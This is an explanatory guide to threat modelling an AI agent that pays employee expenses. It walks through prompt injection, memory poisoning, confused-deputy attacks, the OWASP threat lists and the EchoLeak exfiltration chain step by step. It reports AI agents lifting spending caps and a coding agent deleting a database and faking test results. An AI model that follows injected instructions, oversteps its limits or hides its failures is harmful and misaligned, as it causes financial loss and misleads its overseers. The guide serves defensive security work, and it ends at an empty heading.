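# Threat modelling an AI agent that processes employee expenses

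## What an AI agent is and what a threat model asks about it

An AI agent is software in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) decides which steps to take and calls tools to carry them out. A tool is a function that ordinary software makes available to the model, such as reading a record, sending an email or issuing a payment. Employee expenses are well suited to an agent because the claims are small, numerous and tedious, and most of the work is reading a receipt and comparing it with a rule. But the agent reads documents written by strangers and pays out the company's money, so its developers have good reason to look for weaknesses before they switch it on.

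The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". These representations can be drawings or written descriptions, so a team can start before the system exists.

### One lunch claim, step by step

An agent has more parts than a chatbot. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with cyber security agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, lists the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. These parts are connected by a simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a request for a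 tool call. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

An expense agent can run the same loop with different tools. Suppose an employee uploads a photo of a $40 lunch receipt with a one-line note.

1. The program assembles the context, meaning all the text and images the model has in front of it when it decides what to do next. At this point the context holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the employee's note and the receipt.
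2. The model requests the company's rule on meals. The program searches the policy store, a searchable collection of expense rules, and adds the matching passage to the context.
3. The model requests a search for earlier claims with the same receipt. The search finds none, and that result goes into the context too.
4. The model requests a payment of $40. The payment tool moves the money and returns a confirmation.
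5. The model writes a closing message to the employee. It may also save a note to long-term memory, where the agent keeps things to read back when it handles later claims. The note might record that this restaurant prints the tip on a separate line.

The model produces text, and ordinary software acts on that text to move the money, so a programmer can put a check between the request and the payment. The context also keeps growing. In Bolin's account, each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one until the conversation becomes so long that the program replaces it with a shorter version. So the receipt from step 1 is still in the prompt when the model requests the payment in step 4, and malicious text on that receipt has several chances to affect the model's output.

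### Why the model cannot keep data and instructions apart

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly written sites ran them, an attack called SQL injection after the language databases use. The solution was the parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the command and the visitor's data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and both the developer's instructions and the small print on a receipt reach it as tokens in that same sequence.

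In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by supplying text that the model follows as an instruction against the developer's wishes. In direct prompt injection, the attacker uses the agent's normal input, such as when an employee writes a note on a claim to persuade the agent to ignore a rule. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, such as a receipt or a supplier's invoice, and needs no access to the agent. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the indirect form and demonstrated it on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it.

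Bolin lists four roles that indicate how much weight OpenAI's models should give a piece of text. From highest to lowest, they are system, developer, user and assistant. Model makers train their models to respect such rankings, and this training shapes which instructions a model tends to follow. However, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the ranking as a training objective and a behavioural expectation that the architecture does not guarantee.

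Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied models' internal activity to see why the labels fail. They trained a simple classifier to detect from this activity which role label surrounded a passage. The training passages had identical wording under every label, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the label itself. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening. The classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning with correct labels, 83% when they removed all labels, and 85% when they relabelled the entire conversation as user text. The model's internal representation of who was speaking depended on the style of the text rather than the label.

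Ye and colleagues found the pattern from the single gardening conversation in other models too. Even when they labelled text written like a user's request as tool output, the models still processed it mostly as a user's text. An expense agent may therefore give a sentence on an invoice as much weight as a manager's instruction if it is written the way a manager would write it.

Nobody knows yet whether this gap will be closed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several research directions, including context regions whose contents the model cannot treat as commands. It concludes that today's delimiters, role labels and written warnings are good practice but not a hard security boundary. David C thinks a full fix may never come, and the test results so far support his view. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming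 Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports at least one successful indirect injection against each of 13 leading models. A developer planning an agent now should assume that no hard security boundary exists.

Criminals have started to use the gap. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers messages, found by the security firm Barracuda, that were built to manipulate both the human recipient and any AI assistant reading the mail. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign closer to expenses, which the firm Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. Fraudsters sent financial controllers fake invoices for about $88,000, with hidden text that email-reading agents could see but people could not.

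### The confused deputy and the trust boundary

Injected text does harm because the agent can do things the text's author cannot. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, a term much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, tells a nearly true story about a compiler (a program that translates code) at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

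A confused deputy is a program with more authority than the person making a request, who tricks it into using that authority for them. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having both the user's authority and its own, with no way to keep them apart. An expense agent is in the same position. An employee who claims $40 cannot issue the payment, but the agent can, usually through a service account, which is a login that belongs to software rather than a person. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

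Hardy's remedy was for the user to give the compiler a token that both named the output file and carried the user's own right to write to it, so that it was always clear whose authority applied. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because nothing comparable works inside the model. But the software around the model can still check on whose behalf a payment request arrives.

Where to put such checks depends on the system's trust boundaries, which are the points where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the line between the public internet and a private network as an example, and advises that data crossing a boundary may need to be validated or blocked. The $40 receipt crosses a boundary when it enters the context, and the payment request crosses another on its way to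 the payment tool. Inside the context, nothing reliably separates the receipt from the developer's instructions.

### What memory and the power to pay change

A chatbot that only answers questions about expense policy is also open to prompt injection, but the damage is usually a wrong answer, which the person who gets it may notice. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the open security project OWASP, names memory and tools as the two key openings for attack that agents add. The guide's scenarios include an expense agent.

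One bad document can affect later claims through the agent's memory. Suppose that instead of the remark about tips, the agent had saved a note that a certain supplier never needs to provide receipts. Weeks later, the agent reads the note while handling someone else's claim. Nothing in the second claim looks wrong, so an investigator who examines only that claim will not find the cause. Engineers call this memory poisoning, which means getting false or hostile content into long-term memory so that it affects later decisions.

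Giving the agent the power to pay increases the possible loss. David C's rule of thumb is that the worst outcome of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A payment tool that can send $40 to an employee may also be able to send $40,000 to a stranger, unless something outside the model prevents it. A spending cap helps only if the agent cannot raise it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine out of ten frontier models bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps.

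The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays expense claims needs some form of access to the company's bank account, which seems too sensitive to fit that advice even when the claim is only for lunch. A company that follows the advice strictly would let the agent prepare payments but have someone else make them.

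### A rule-based system can be cheated too

Before language models, most companies that automated expenses used fixed rules. The employee fills in a form, and code compares the amount with a limit, checks that a receipt is attached and passes the claim to a manager if it breaks a rule. The system stores the employee's note as a string of characters, and nothing written in it can change what the code does next.

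People still defraud expense software that checks claims against fixed rules. An employee can invent a lunch, alter the total on a receipt or split one expensive dinner into two claims below the limit. These claims will pass every rule because the rules only compare fields on a form and can't verify that a meal took place. Fraudsters can also bypass the software by deceiving staff. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, reports a campaign of more than a million emails in August 2026, in which attackers posed as chief executives and told accounts payable departments to pay invoices of nearly $50,000. The fraud did not depend on the recipients using an AI agent.

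An expense agent is still exposed to ordinary expense fraud. A well-forged receipt with no instructions on it can get past an agent just as it gets past a form, so a team that looks only for prompt injection will miss these older kinds of fraud. The agent is also a new target. In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, Arzu Abbasova argues that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI that people ask for help.

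An agent can catch some improper claims that a fixed rule would miss. It can read the receipt and notice that the "lunch" was a bottle of perfume, which a form with only an amount and a category would not reveal. But the company loses the predictability of a fixed rule, because an agent may treat two wordings of the same claim differently.

### The four questions

Threat modelling gives a team an order for working through all this. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the four questions that Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014 and that many teams now use. Answering each question produces a written record.

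A team answers *What are we working on?* by describing the system, usually with a data flow diagram that shows the parts, the data moving between them and the trust boundaries. For the lunch claim, the diagram would show the policy store, the memory, the payment tool and the receipt entering the context. Shostack warns against rewording the question as "What are we building?", because that pulls in everything the team has ever built and the analysis never ends.

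Answering "What can go wrong?" produces a list of threats. Microsoft asks that each entry state who the attacker is, what must already be true, what the attacker does, and how this affects people and assets. "Prompt injection" alone would not meet that standard. A usable entry might read, "Where no person checks payments, a supplier whose invoices reach the agent puts instructions in an invoice, and the company pays money it does not owe."

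The team answers *What are we going to do about it?* by recording a decision for each threat. It can reduce the risk, remove it by dropping a feature, transfer it (to an insurer, say) or accept it. Decisions that need work become tasks in the team's ordinary tracking system. Shostack treats the repair work as separate from threat modelling, partly because teams that combine the two come to think of modelling as slow and expensive.

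*Did we do a good enough job?* OWASP's *Threat modeling in practice* answers this with a retrospective that reviews the quality and progress of the work, and Microsoft adds that the threat model should be the starting point for a security test plan. Shostack himself prefers to ask whether the team did "a good job". He and his colleagues put "good enough" in the Manifesto with beginners in mind, but he thinks it draws attention away from the long term. With either wording, a team needs test results to answer the question for an agent, because a defence that stops one phrasing of an attack may not stop another.

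OWASP suggests collecting these papers in a single threat model document, along with the assumptions behind them, so that someone can challenge the assumptions later. Much of the document fits in a table called a threat register. Each row describes an attack path, which is the full chain of steps from an attacker's first input to the harm. It also lists the path's rank, the controls against it (measures that prevent, limit or reveal a step), the person responsible and a test of whether the controls work.

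## Published threat models of an expense agent and the methods behind them

OWASP has published two analyses that a team planning an expense agent can start from. Both are short, and each covers problems the other leaves out. They are a good source of ideas, but neither is a finished threat model, and the team will still need its own method.

### OWASP's nine threats

Version 1.1 of OWASP's *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, from December 2025, lists threats to agents numbered T1 to T17 and closes with three example systems. One of them handles employee expenses through robotic process automation (RPA), software that takes over repetitive office tasks. OWASP describes this system in one sentence, as an agent that extracts information from claims, processes the attached documents and routes them through the company's financial workflow. It then lists nine threats, each with a short example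 that depends on something the description leaves out.

| Threat | OWASP's example | What the example assumes |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | An attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent transactions. The agent flags them at first and later approves them as normal. | The agent adapts to past claims, and nobody corrects it. |
| T2 Tool misuse | A malformed invoice causes the agent to export customer records and email them to the attacker. | The agent can read customer records and email any address. |
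| T3 Privilege compromise | A crafted request causes the agent to switch from a restricted role to an administrator's. | The agent can change its own role, and the check on such changes is weak. |
| T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | Instructions in a submitted document put speed above security, and the agent approves high-value transactions without verifying them. | The agent can approve large sums and can skip verification. |
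| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | An attacker exploits targets for processing time to get fraudulent transactions fast-tracked. | The agent has speed targets that can override its checks. |
| T8 Repudiation and untraceability | A prompt injection causes a logging agent to remove fraudulent transactions from the logs. | A separate agent keeps the logs and can delete entries. |
| T10 Overwhelming the human in the loop | A prompt injection produces thousands of low-priority approval requests, and reviewers rubber-stamp the serious fraud among them. | People review claims, and nothing limits how many requests reach them. |
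| T12 Agent communication poisoning | An attacker exploits badly configured links between agents to generate fake reconciliation reports that hide withdrawals. | Several agents exchange messages, and finance staff rely on the reports. |
| T13 Rogue agents | A compromised HR agent grants fraudulent salary increases. | An HR agent exists and has payroll permissions. |

OWASP describes an agent that reads and routes claims. These assumptions make the system much bigger by letting the agent approve transactions, send email and change its own permissions, and by adding a logging agent and an HR agent. The T13 example does not involve an expense claim. A developer with a single agent can cross out T12 and T13. If ordinary software keeps the logs, T8 needs rewording to cover whether the agent's service account can delete entries.

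The T2 example makes the strangest assumption, which is that an agent that reimburses staff can read customer records. OWASP does not explain why it has this access. The agent might need to check the client's name on a claim for a business dinner, but that requires looking up one name, not exporting the whole database. The email tool is easier to justify, since the agent has to tell people when it rejects a claim. But those people all work for the company, so the tool doesn't need to send to outside addresses.

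OWASP also gives two inconsistent definitions of T7. The main table describes harmful strategies that an agent develops "without direct malicious input", but the definition a few pages later includes attackers who exploit prompt injection. The expense example involves an attacker, so it fits only the later definition and is hard to distinguish from T6. An example without an attacker would be more useful. If a company set a target of closing every claim within a day, the agent might lose it money by approving claims with unreadable receipts, because asking for a better photo would mean missing the target.

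Some threats missing from the example seem more likely than some it includes. One is T15, human manipulation, which the same document illustrates elsewhere with a case of invoice fraud. Hidden instructions cause an office assistant to show an attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's, and an employee pays the wrong account. An expense agent that summarises invoices for a human approver could cause the same loss. The example also omits the policy store, because OWASP covers retrieval problems in its separate list for language model applications. OWASP leaves general threats to its other guides, so the example doesn't cover forged receipts or claims for meals that never took place.

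The example deals properly with only one of Shostack's four questions, "What can go wrong?" It has no diagram and no list of the agent's permissions, so a reader cannot check whether an attack is possible. OWASP does not rank the nine threats or suggest tests for them, although readers can look up each threat's number in a table of general countermeasures. OWASP offers the example as an illustration and advises practitioners to choose a method that suits their organisation. A team that only copies the nine headings into its own document has not completed a threat model.

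In the format Microsoft asks for, T2 might read, "Where the agent can read customer records and email outside addresses, a supplier puts instructions in an invoice, and the agent sends the supplier the records." The team can then check whether the opening condition holds. If the service account has no access to the customer database, they can record that and move on to the next threat. If someone grants the access a year later, the team can see from the entry why it matters.

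### The earlier analysis and its quieter failures

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* came out in April 2025, eight months before version 1.1. It applies OWASP's threat list to systems in which several agents work together. *Case Studies*, part of a GitHub playbook derived from the guide, summarises the guide's expense case. Although the guide is about multi-agent systems, this case has only one agent, with a policy store, tools and human review, which is closer to what a company would probably build first.

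The playbook's first finding is that the agent may approve a receipt on one submission and flag it on another, because a language model's output can vary from run to run. An employee could exploit this by resubmitting a claim. If the agent approves a doubtful claim one time in five, and the attempts are independent, an employee who submits it five times has a 67% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.8⁵). A search for duplicates would prevent this only if it covered rejected claims as well as paid ones.

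Several findings concern the company's rules. In a typical policy store, software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. If the company lowers its meal limit but nobody converts the new text, the search keeps returning the old limit. The playbook's term for this is semantic drift. An employee can also word a claim to resemble an approved category, so that the search returns a more permissive passage. Even if the store is up to date, the agent may apply the company's default policy to someone whose department has its own.

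The agent may also skip a check. In the playbook's case, the software that runs the agent allows steps out of order, so the agent can go straight from gathering data to approval. For the $40 lunch, the agent could request the payment without first searching for earlier claims with the same receipt. The basic loop doesn't prevent this, because the model chooses the next tool each time.

Two more findings concern credentials and logs rather than the agent's decisions. The first is that someone has accidentally committed the service account's credentials to a code repository, and an attacker who finds them can log in to the company's finance system without using the agent. The second is that a compromised agent deletes only selected log entries, so the audit trail still looks plausible.

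The playbook calls one combination the most dangerous. The model invents a rule, the policy search returns a passage that seems to support it, and the agent approves a claim on that basis. The second step can easily happen because a simple similarity search returns the closest passages in the store even when none of them applies. The ranking is a guess, since the playbook doesn't estimate how often this combination happens or how much it would cost.

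This analysis is valuable because half of its findings need no attacker. Outdated limits, the wrong department's rules, skipped checks and variable decisions can all cost money in normal use, and a team that looked only for malicious documents would miss them. The playbook's version has much less on hostile instructions inside documents, which OWASP's December example covers better. The playbook's version too lacks a diagram, a list of permissions and tests.

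*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) identifies further gaps in the guide, such as unsafe delegation and covert coordination between agents. Most of these gaps matter little to a company with one agent, but metric overfitting, where a system does well on a measure without doing the job well, is an exception. It could affect an agent that managers judge by the number of claims it closes.

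### Numbers that change meaning

The same threat number can refer to different threats in these documents. In version 1.1, T16 is the abuse of protocols that connect agents, and T17 is supply chain compromise, in which a harmful component, such as a tampered model or software library, comes from outside. In the playbook, T16 is inconsistent decisions and T17 is outdated policy passages. *Threat Taxonomy*, another page of the playbook, describes T16 to T47 as the project's own numbering, with no official status at OWASP.

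The lower threat numbers are safer to rely on, but even their meanings have shifted slightly. T14 in OWASP's list covers people who exploit delegation between agents, so it requires more than one agent. The playbook's T14 is broad enough to include an ordinary confused deputy.

OWASP (2025) also released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025, with its own numbering from ASI01 to ASI10. T1 on the longer list (memory poisoning) corresponds to ASI06 on this one, and T6 (goal manipulation) corresponds to ASI01. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) matches most of the ten entries to real incidents, which makes the list useful for persuading a sceptical manager that the threats are real.

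The lists sometimes classify the same incident differently. Replit's coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. Sotiropoulos and colleagues file this under rogue agents. Version 1.1 files it under supply chain attacks, although OWASP itself attributes it partly to poor separation between test and live systems. Because the categories overlap, a team can waste a lot of time arguing over which one is right. It is better to write the threat's name in the register, followed by the document, version and number.

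The newer editions don't overturn the earlier work, but their changed rankings add to the confusion. OWASP (2026) announced a new Top 10 for language model applications in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems* that excessive agency, which means giving an application more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires, rose from sixth place to third. Supply chain weaknesses held third place in the 2025 edition, so references to "number three on the OWASP list" now need to include the year.

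In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls this the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. He says expert opinion and the incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity sells agent security, but the change still gives an expense team good reason to examine permissions early.

OWASP published *Securing Agentic Applications V2* on November 10, 2026. It covers secure architecture, access controls, runtime protection, and testing. It is written for people who build and defend agents, so it will be most useful when a team chooses controls. Neither this guide nor the September list is a new edition of the T1 to T17 threats.

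### Four ways to look for threats

STRIDE is the oldest of the common methods. Engineers at Microsoft devised it in the late 1990s, and the name is made from the initials of six kinds of threat. For an expense agent, they might look like this:

- **Spoofing:** someone submits a claim under a colleague's name.
- **Tampering:** someone alters a receipt, a policy passage or a note in the agent's memory.
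- **Repudiation:** an employee denies having made a claim, and the company has no record to prove otherwise.
- **Information disclosure:** the agent emails one employee's bank details to another.
- **Denial of service:** a flood of hundred-page invoices stops the agent from handling real claims.
- **Elevation of privilege:** an employee who may only submit claims gets the agent to approve one.

Analysts usually go through the system diagram part by part and ask which of the six STRIDE categories could affect each part. Many security engineers already know the method, and it's hard to forget a category. But prompt injection is not one of the categories, so the analyst has to recognise it as tampering with the context that often leads to elevation of privilege. Inconsistent decisions don't fit any category well. OWASP similarly complains that methods like STRIDE grew out of traditional software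 weaknesses and that teams must extend them or map them to AI.

OWASP's decision path has six questions about whether the agent works out its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, relies on authentication, needs human involvement and works with other agents. Each "yes" adds a group of threats from the list. The questions are quick to answer, but they do not narrow the list much. An expense agent with memory, tools, a service account and a human reviewer gets five yeses, which leaves 14 of the 17 threats. The three excluded threats are T12, T13 and T14, two of which appear in OWASP's own expense example.

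*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO, which divides a system into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The team looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that cross layers. The playbook's findings range so widely because they fall in different layers. Inconsistent decisions belong to the foundation model, outdated passages to data operations, and skipped checks to the agent framework. Someone applying STRIDE to a diagram of the payment process could easily overlook all three.

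MAESTRO takes more effort, which not every team puts in. Leath and Huang (2026) report in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that security teams keep telling them agents are running in production without threat models, and they don't think the cause is a lack of knowledge. The GitHub playbook has a shortened version, *Quickstart*, which allots 30 minutes to five steps: business context, layers, trust boundaries, the top threats and quick countermeasures. Ten of those minutes go to the threats, which is enough for a first list but not for much thought about any item on it.

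Scenario tracing starts from a particular attacker or harm and works through the system one step at a time. A team might ask how a supplier could get the company to pay an invoice twice, then work out what the supplier sends, where the text goes, what the model might request and which software carries out the request. Attack trees are a more formal version that records the alternatives at each step. Tracing produces complete attack paths, but only the ones the team thinks to look for.

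### EchoLeak and the case against checking part by part

Supporters of MAESTRO have a more serious objection to older habits of analysis. According to *Case Studies*, analysing one layer at a time will miss the most dangerous chains of attack. The same objection applies to using STRIDE on one component at a time, and to filling in MAESTRO's seven layers and stopping there.

EchoLeak is a good test case for this. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it, and it was publicly disclosed in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, after Microsoft had fixed it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it to illustrate ASI01, agent goal hijack. The attack had four steps.

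1. The attacker emailed an employee. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection missed the instructions because they read as if the attacker meant them for the human recipient.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot's search added the email to the context, alongside confidential company material.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and placed confidential data in the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but one way of writing them got through.
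4. The employee's browser tried to load the image. It could load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other addresses on request. The data reached the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

Much of this was normal behaviour. Inboxes accept mail from strangers, search tools find relevant messages and browsers load images. An analyst who looked at each of these separately might not have worried, which supports the objection. But steps 1, 3 and 4 each also depended on a faulty safeguard, and an analyst could have found each fault by examining that safeguard alone. It was harder to see how much the faults mattered in combination. For example, an approved site that fetches outside content seems like a small problem unless confidential data can end up in the address it fetches.

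Defenders of STRIDE can reply that its six categories describe kinds of harm, and that an analyst can apply them to a whole path. In EchoLeak, the path runs from an attacker's email to the attacker's server. The attacker tampers with the model's context, gains the use of the employee's access (elevation of privilege) and receives confidential data (information disclosure). An analyst who traces how information could get from the email to the server has to examine the browser, which a review of the model alone would leave out.

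The reply is convincing but incomplete. EchoLeak is evidence against examining parts in isolation, which STRIDE does not require. But STRIDE does not trace the path through those parts either, so someone has to do that first. In both EchoLeak and OWASP's T2 example, the system takes in an outsider's document, adds company records to the same context and sends a message out. Separate reviews of the invoice reader, customer database and email tool in the T2 example could each conclude that the part works as intended.

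### What suits a small team

Two or three developers with one expense agent should trace scenarios, using STRIDE's six categories as prompts along each path. They know the system well enough to follow a receipt through it and don't need to learn new vocabulary first. Most of the serious harms involve money going to the wrong person or private data leaving the company, so the developers can start with those and work backwards. They can record each path as a row in the threat register.

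MAESTRO makes more sense when several agents pass work to one another, or when separate departments manage the data, the servers and the agent. A small company that rents both its model and its servers would have few decisions to make in some of MAESTRO's seven layers.

The main risk with tracing is overlooking a whole type of threat. Checking for this afterwards with OWASP's six questions takes little effort, provided the team treats the resulting list as reminders and crosses out threats that depend on things its agent cannot do. The team should also go through the playbook's failures that need no attacker, because people who have been concentrating on attackers tend to forget them. The team can easily check for some of these failures by submitting one claim several times and comparing the decisions, or by changing a meal limit and seeing which figure the agent uses the next day.

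## Describing the system before looking for threats

To answer Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", a team needs to write down what is worth protecting, who might attack, how data moves through the system and what the team has assumed.

### The example agent

Our example is an invented company whose 2,000 employees submit 3,000 expense claims a month, averaging $150 each and totalling $450,000. The company's developers have written the first draft of an agent to process these claims, and "the example agent" means this draft.

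Employees submit claims through an app, with a short note and a photo of the receipt. They can also forward paperwork to a claims inbox. The inbox accepts mail from any sender because hotels and airlines email their invoices there directly. The agent reads each message to match it with a claim. If a claim is for $250 or less and passes the agent's checks, the agent pays it without human review. It pays 2,400 claims a month this way. The other 600 go to three finance reviewers, and the agent pays the ones they approve.

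The agent does all of this through one service account, which can:

- read claims and attachments
- search the policy store
- read HR records
- read and write long-term memory
- email any address
- change a claim's status
- edit bank details
- issue payments of up to $10,000
- write the agent's own log

The developers had reasons for the more surprising items. Employees who change banks would rather email the agent than fill in a form, and reviewers occasionally approve a claim for several thousand dollars, which the agent then has to pay. But the $250 limit exists only in the agent's standing instructions. The bank enforces only the $10,000 limit, so it would carry out a $10,000 payment for a claim that no reviewer had seen, and 45 such payments would equal a normal month's claims.

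The Australian Signals Directorate warns that organisations tend to grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. It gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking.

### What is worth protecting

Security engineers call the things worth protecting assets. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to start with assets and then consider attacks. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) argues for the same order, saying it helps defenders see how any weakness, conventional or specific to AI, would affect their assets.

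| Asset | Where it is | What a loss might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The company's bank account | The agent pays for a dinner that never took place. |
| Bank details | Payee records, one for each employee | A changed account number diverts an employee's reimbursements to a thief. |
| Personal data | HR records, claims and receipts, with copies in memory and the log | A stranger receives an employee's home address, or a receipt from a clinic. |
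| Correct books | The claims database and the accounts that draw on it | The agent pays a claim but leaves it marked as unpaid. |
| Audit trail | The agent's log | Nobody can work out why the agent made a payment. |

A list like this makes published threats much easier to sort. The example agent can't read customer records, so OWASP's example of stolen customer data doesn't apply as written. But the agent can read HR records and email any address, so an attacker could steal employees' data in the same way.

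Correct accounting records are the easiest asset on the list to neglect, because a false entry may not cost anything at first. Microsoft says teams often under-protect abstract assets such as correctness and trust, although failures there cause the most lasting damage. It also suggests asking which actions the system should never take. For instance, the example agent should never change bank details because of text in an attachment or pay the same receipt twice. Specific prohibitions like these are easy to turn into tests later.

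### Who might attack, and what they can touch

| Attacker | What they start with | What they can touch |
|---|---|---|
| A dishonest employee | A valid login and a good knowledge of the rules | The claim form, the note, the receipts they upload and their emails to the agent |
| A merchant or supplier | Customers who submit its paperwork | Everything printed on a receipt or invoice |
| An outsider who can email the claims inbox | The address | The subject, body and attachments of a message |
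| Someone with a stolen employee login | Another person's identity | Everything that employee can touch, including their past claims and requests to change their bank details |

The merchant has no account with the company and may never contact it, because an honest employee delivers the merchant's text. A team that thinks only about users can miss this. *Templates*, a page of fill-in forms from the GitHub playbook, has a field for whether a system's users are internal or external, and explains that external-facing systems attract a wider range of attackers. Its completed example, an agent that processes financial documents, has "Internal" in that field. "Internal" would also be correct for the expense agent, but misleading, because strangers write much of what it reads.

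*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, another page of the playbook, has a broader list of attackers: external attackers, malicious insiders, compromised agents, nation-states and automated threats. Most expense teams can leave out nation-states. Automation is more a method than a type of attacker, since any of the four attackers in the table could use software to send a thousand claims.

The playbook recommends always including the compromised agent, because an agent that follows an attacker's text has an insider's access. That is a fair reminder of how much damage is possible. For a single agent, though, it seems better to treat the compromise as a step in an attack path, because somebody still has to write the text and collect the money, and a row that names only the agent lets the team skip identifying the attacker.

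Some losses don't involve an attacker. For example, an employee uploads a blurred photo and the agent misreads $18 as $78, or a reviewer trusts the agent's summary and doesn't open the receipt. Microsoft counts this kind of overreliance as accidental misuse and includes it in threat modelling, so the team should list it alongside the four attackers.

### Drawing the data flows

A data flow diagram can be plain text. In the one below, each line is one movement of data, a double arrow marks a trust boundary, and the letter identifies the boundary. "Program" means the ordinary software that runs the agent's loop.

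```
INTO THE COMPANY
 1  Employee             =A=>  Claims app          form, note, receipt photo
 2  Anyone with address  =A=>  Claims inbox        message, attachments
 3  App and inbox        --->  Claims database     claim, attachments

INTO THE CONTEXT
 4  Developers' files    --->  Context             instructions, tool list
 5  Claims database      =B=>  Context             claim, note, receipt, email
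 6  Policy store         =B=>  Context             matching rules
 7  HR records           =B=>  Context             employee's record
 8  Long-term memory     =B=>  Context             notes from earlier claims

TO AND FROM THE MODEL
 9  Context              =D=>  Model (rented)      the whole prompt
10  Model                =C=>  Program             tool request or message

OUT OF THE PROGRAM
11  Program              --->  Claims database     new status, summary
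12  Program              --->  Payee records       new bank details
13  Program              =D=>  Bank                payment, up to $10,000
14  Program              =D=>  Any email address   message
15  Program              --->  Long-term memory    new note
16  Program              --->  Log                 each step and its text

TO AND FROM THE REVIEWERS
17  Claims database      =E=>  Finance reviewers   claim, receipt, summary
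18  Finance reviewers    --->  Claims database     approval or rejection
```

The quickest way to check a diagram is to follow one claim through it. The $40 lunch from earlier enters at flow 1 and reaches the context through flows 3 and 5. The model requests the meal rule (flow 10), which arrives through flow 6, and after a few more rounds the program sends the payment through flow 13. If the team has to invent a step to get from the receipt to the payment, the diagram has a gap.

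The team can also follow an asset through the system. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* recommends recording where each asset is created, stored, transmitted, processed and destroyed. Suppose an employee emails the agent a new account number. The number arrives through flow 2, goes into the claims database (3) and then the context (5), and is sent to the model's provider (9). The program writes it to the payee record (12) and copies it into the log (16). The developers probably thought only of the payee record, but the number is now in at least three of the company's own systems, and nobody has decided when to delete the other copies. *Templates* recommends flagging any asset whose destruction entry is "Never".

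How much detail to include is a matter of judgement, but a reasonable rule is to draw two things separately if different people can write to them or if only one of them holds an asset. The app and the inbox feed the same database, but only the app requires a login, so they get separate lines. If the claims database runs on three servers, the diagram can show them as one because the same people control all three. A diagram with eighty flows would be more complete, but few people would read or correct it.

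Text has an advantage over a drawing because the team can store it alongside the agent's code. A colleague reviewing a change can then see when someone has added a tool without adding it to the diagram. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* describes a similar practice, in which a threat model contains a diagram in Mermaid (a text notation that software converts into a picture), a table of threats and a classification of the data. An AI agent questions the developer and drafts the document, and the developer confirms each threat before it goes in. The draft depends on the developer's answers, so someone still has to compare it with the running system.

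### Parts that teams leave out

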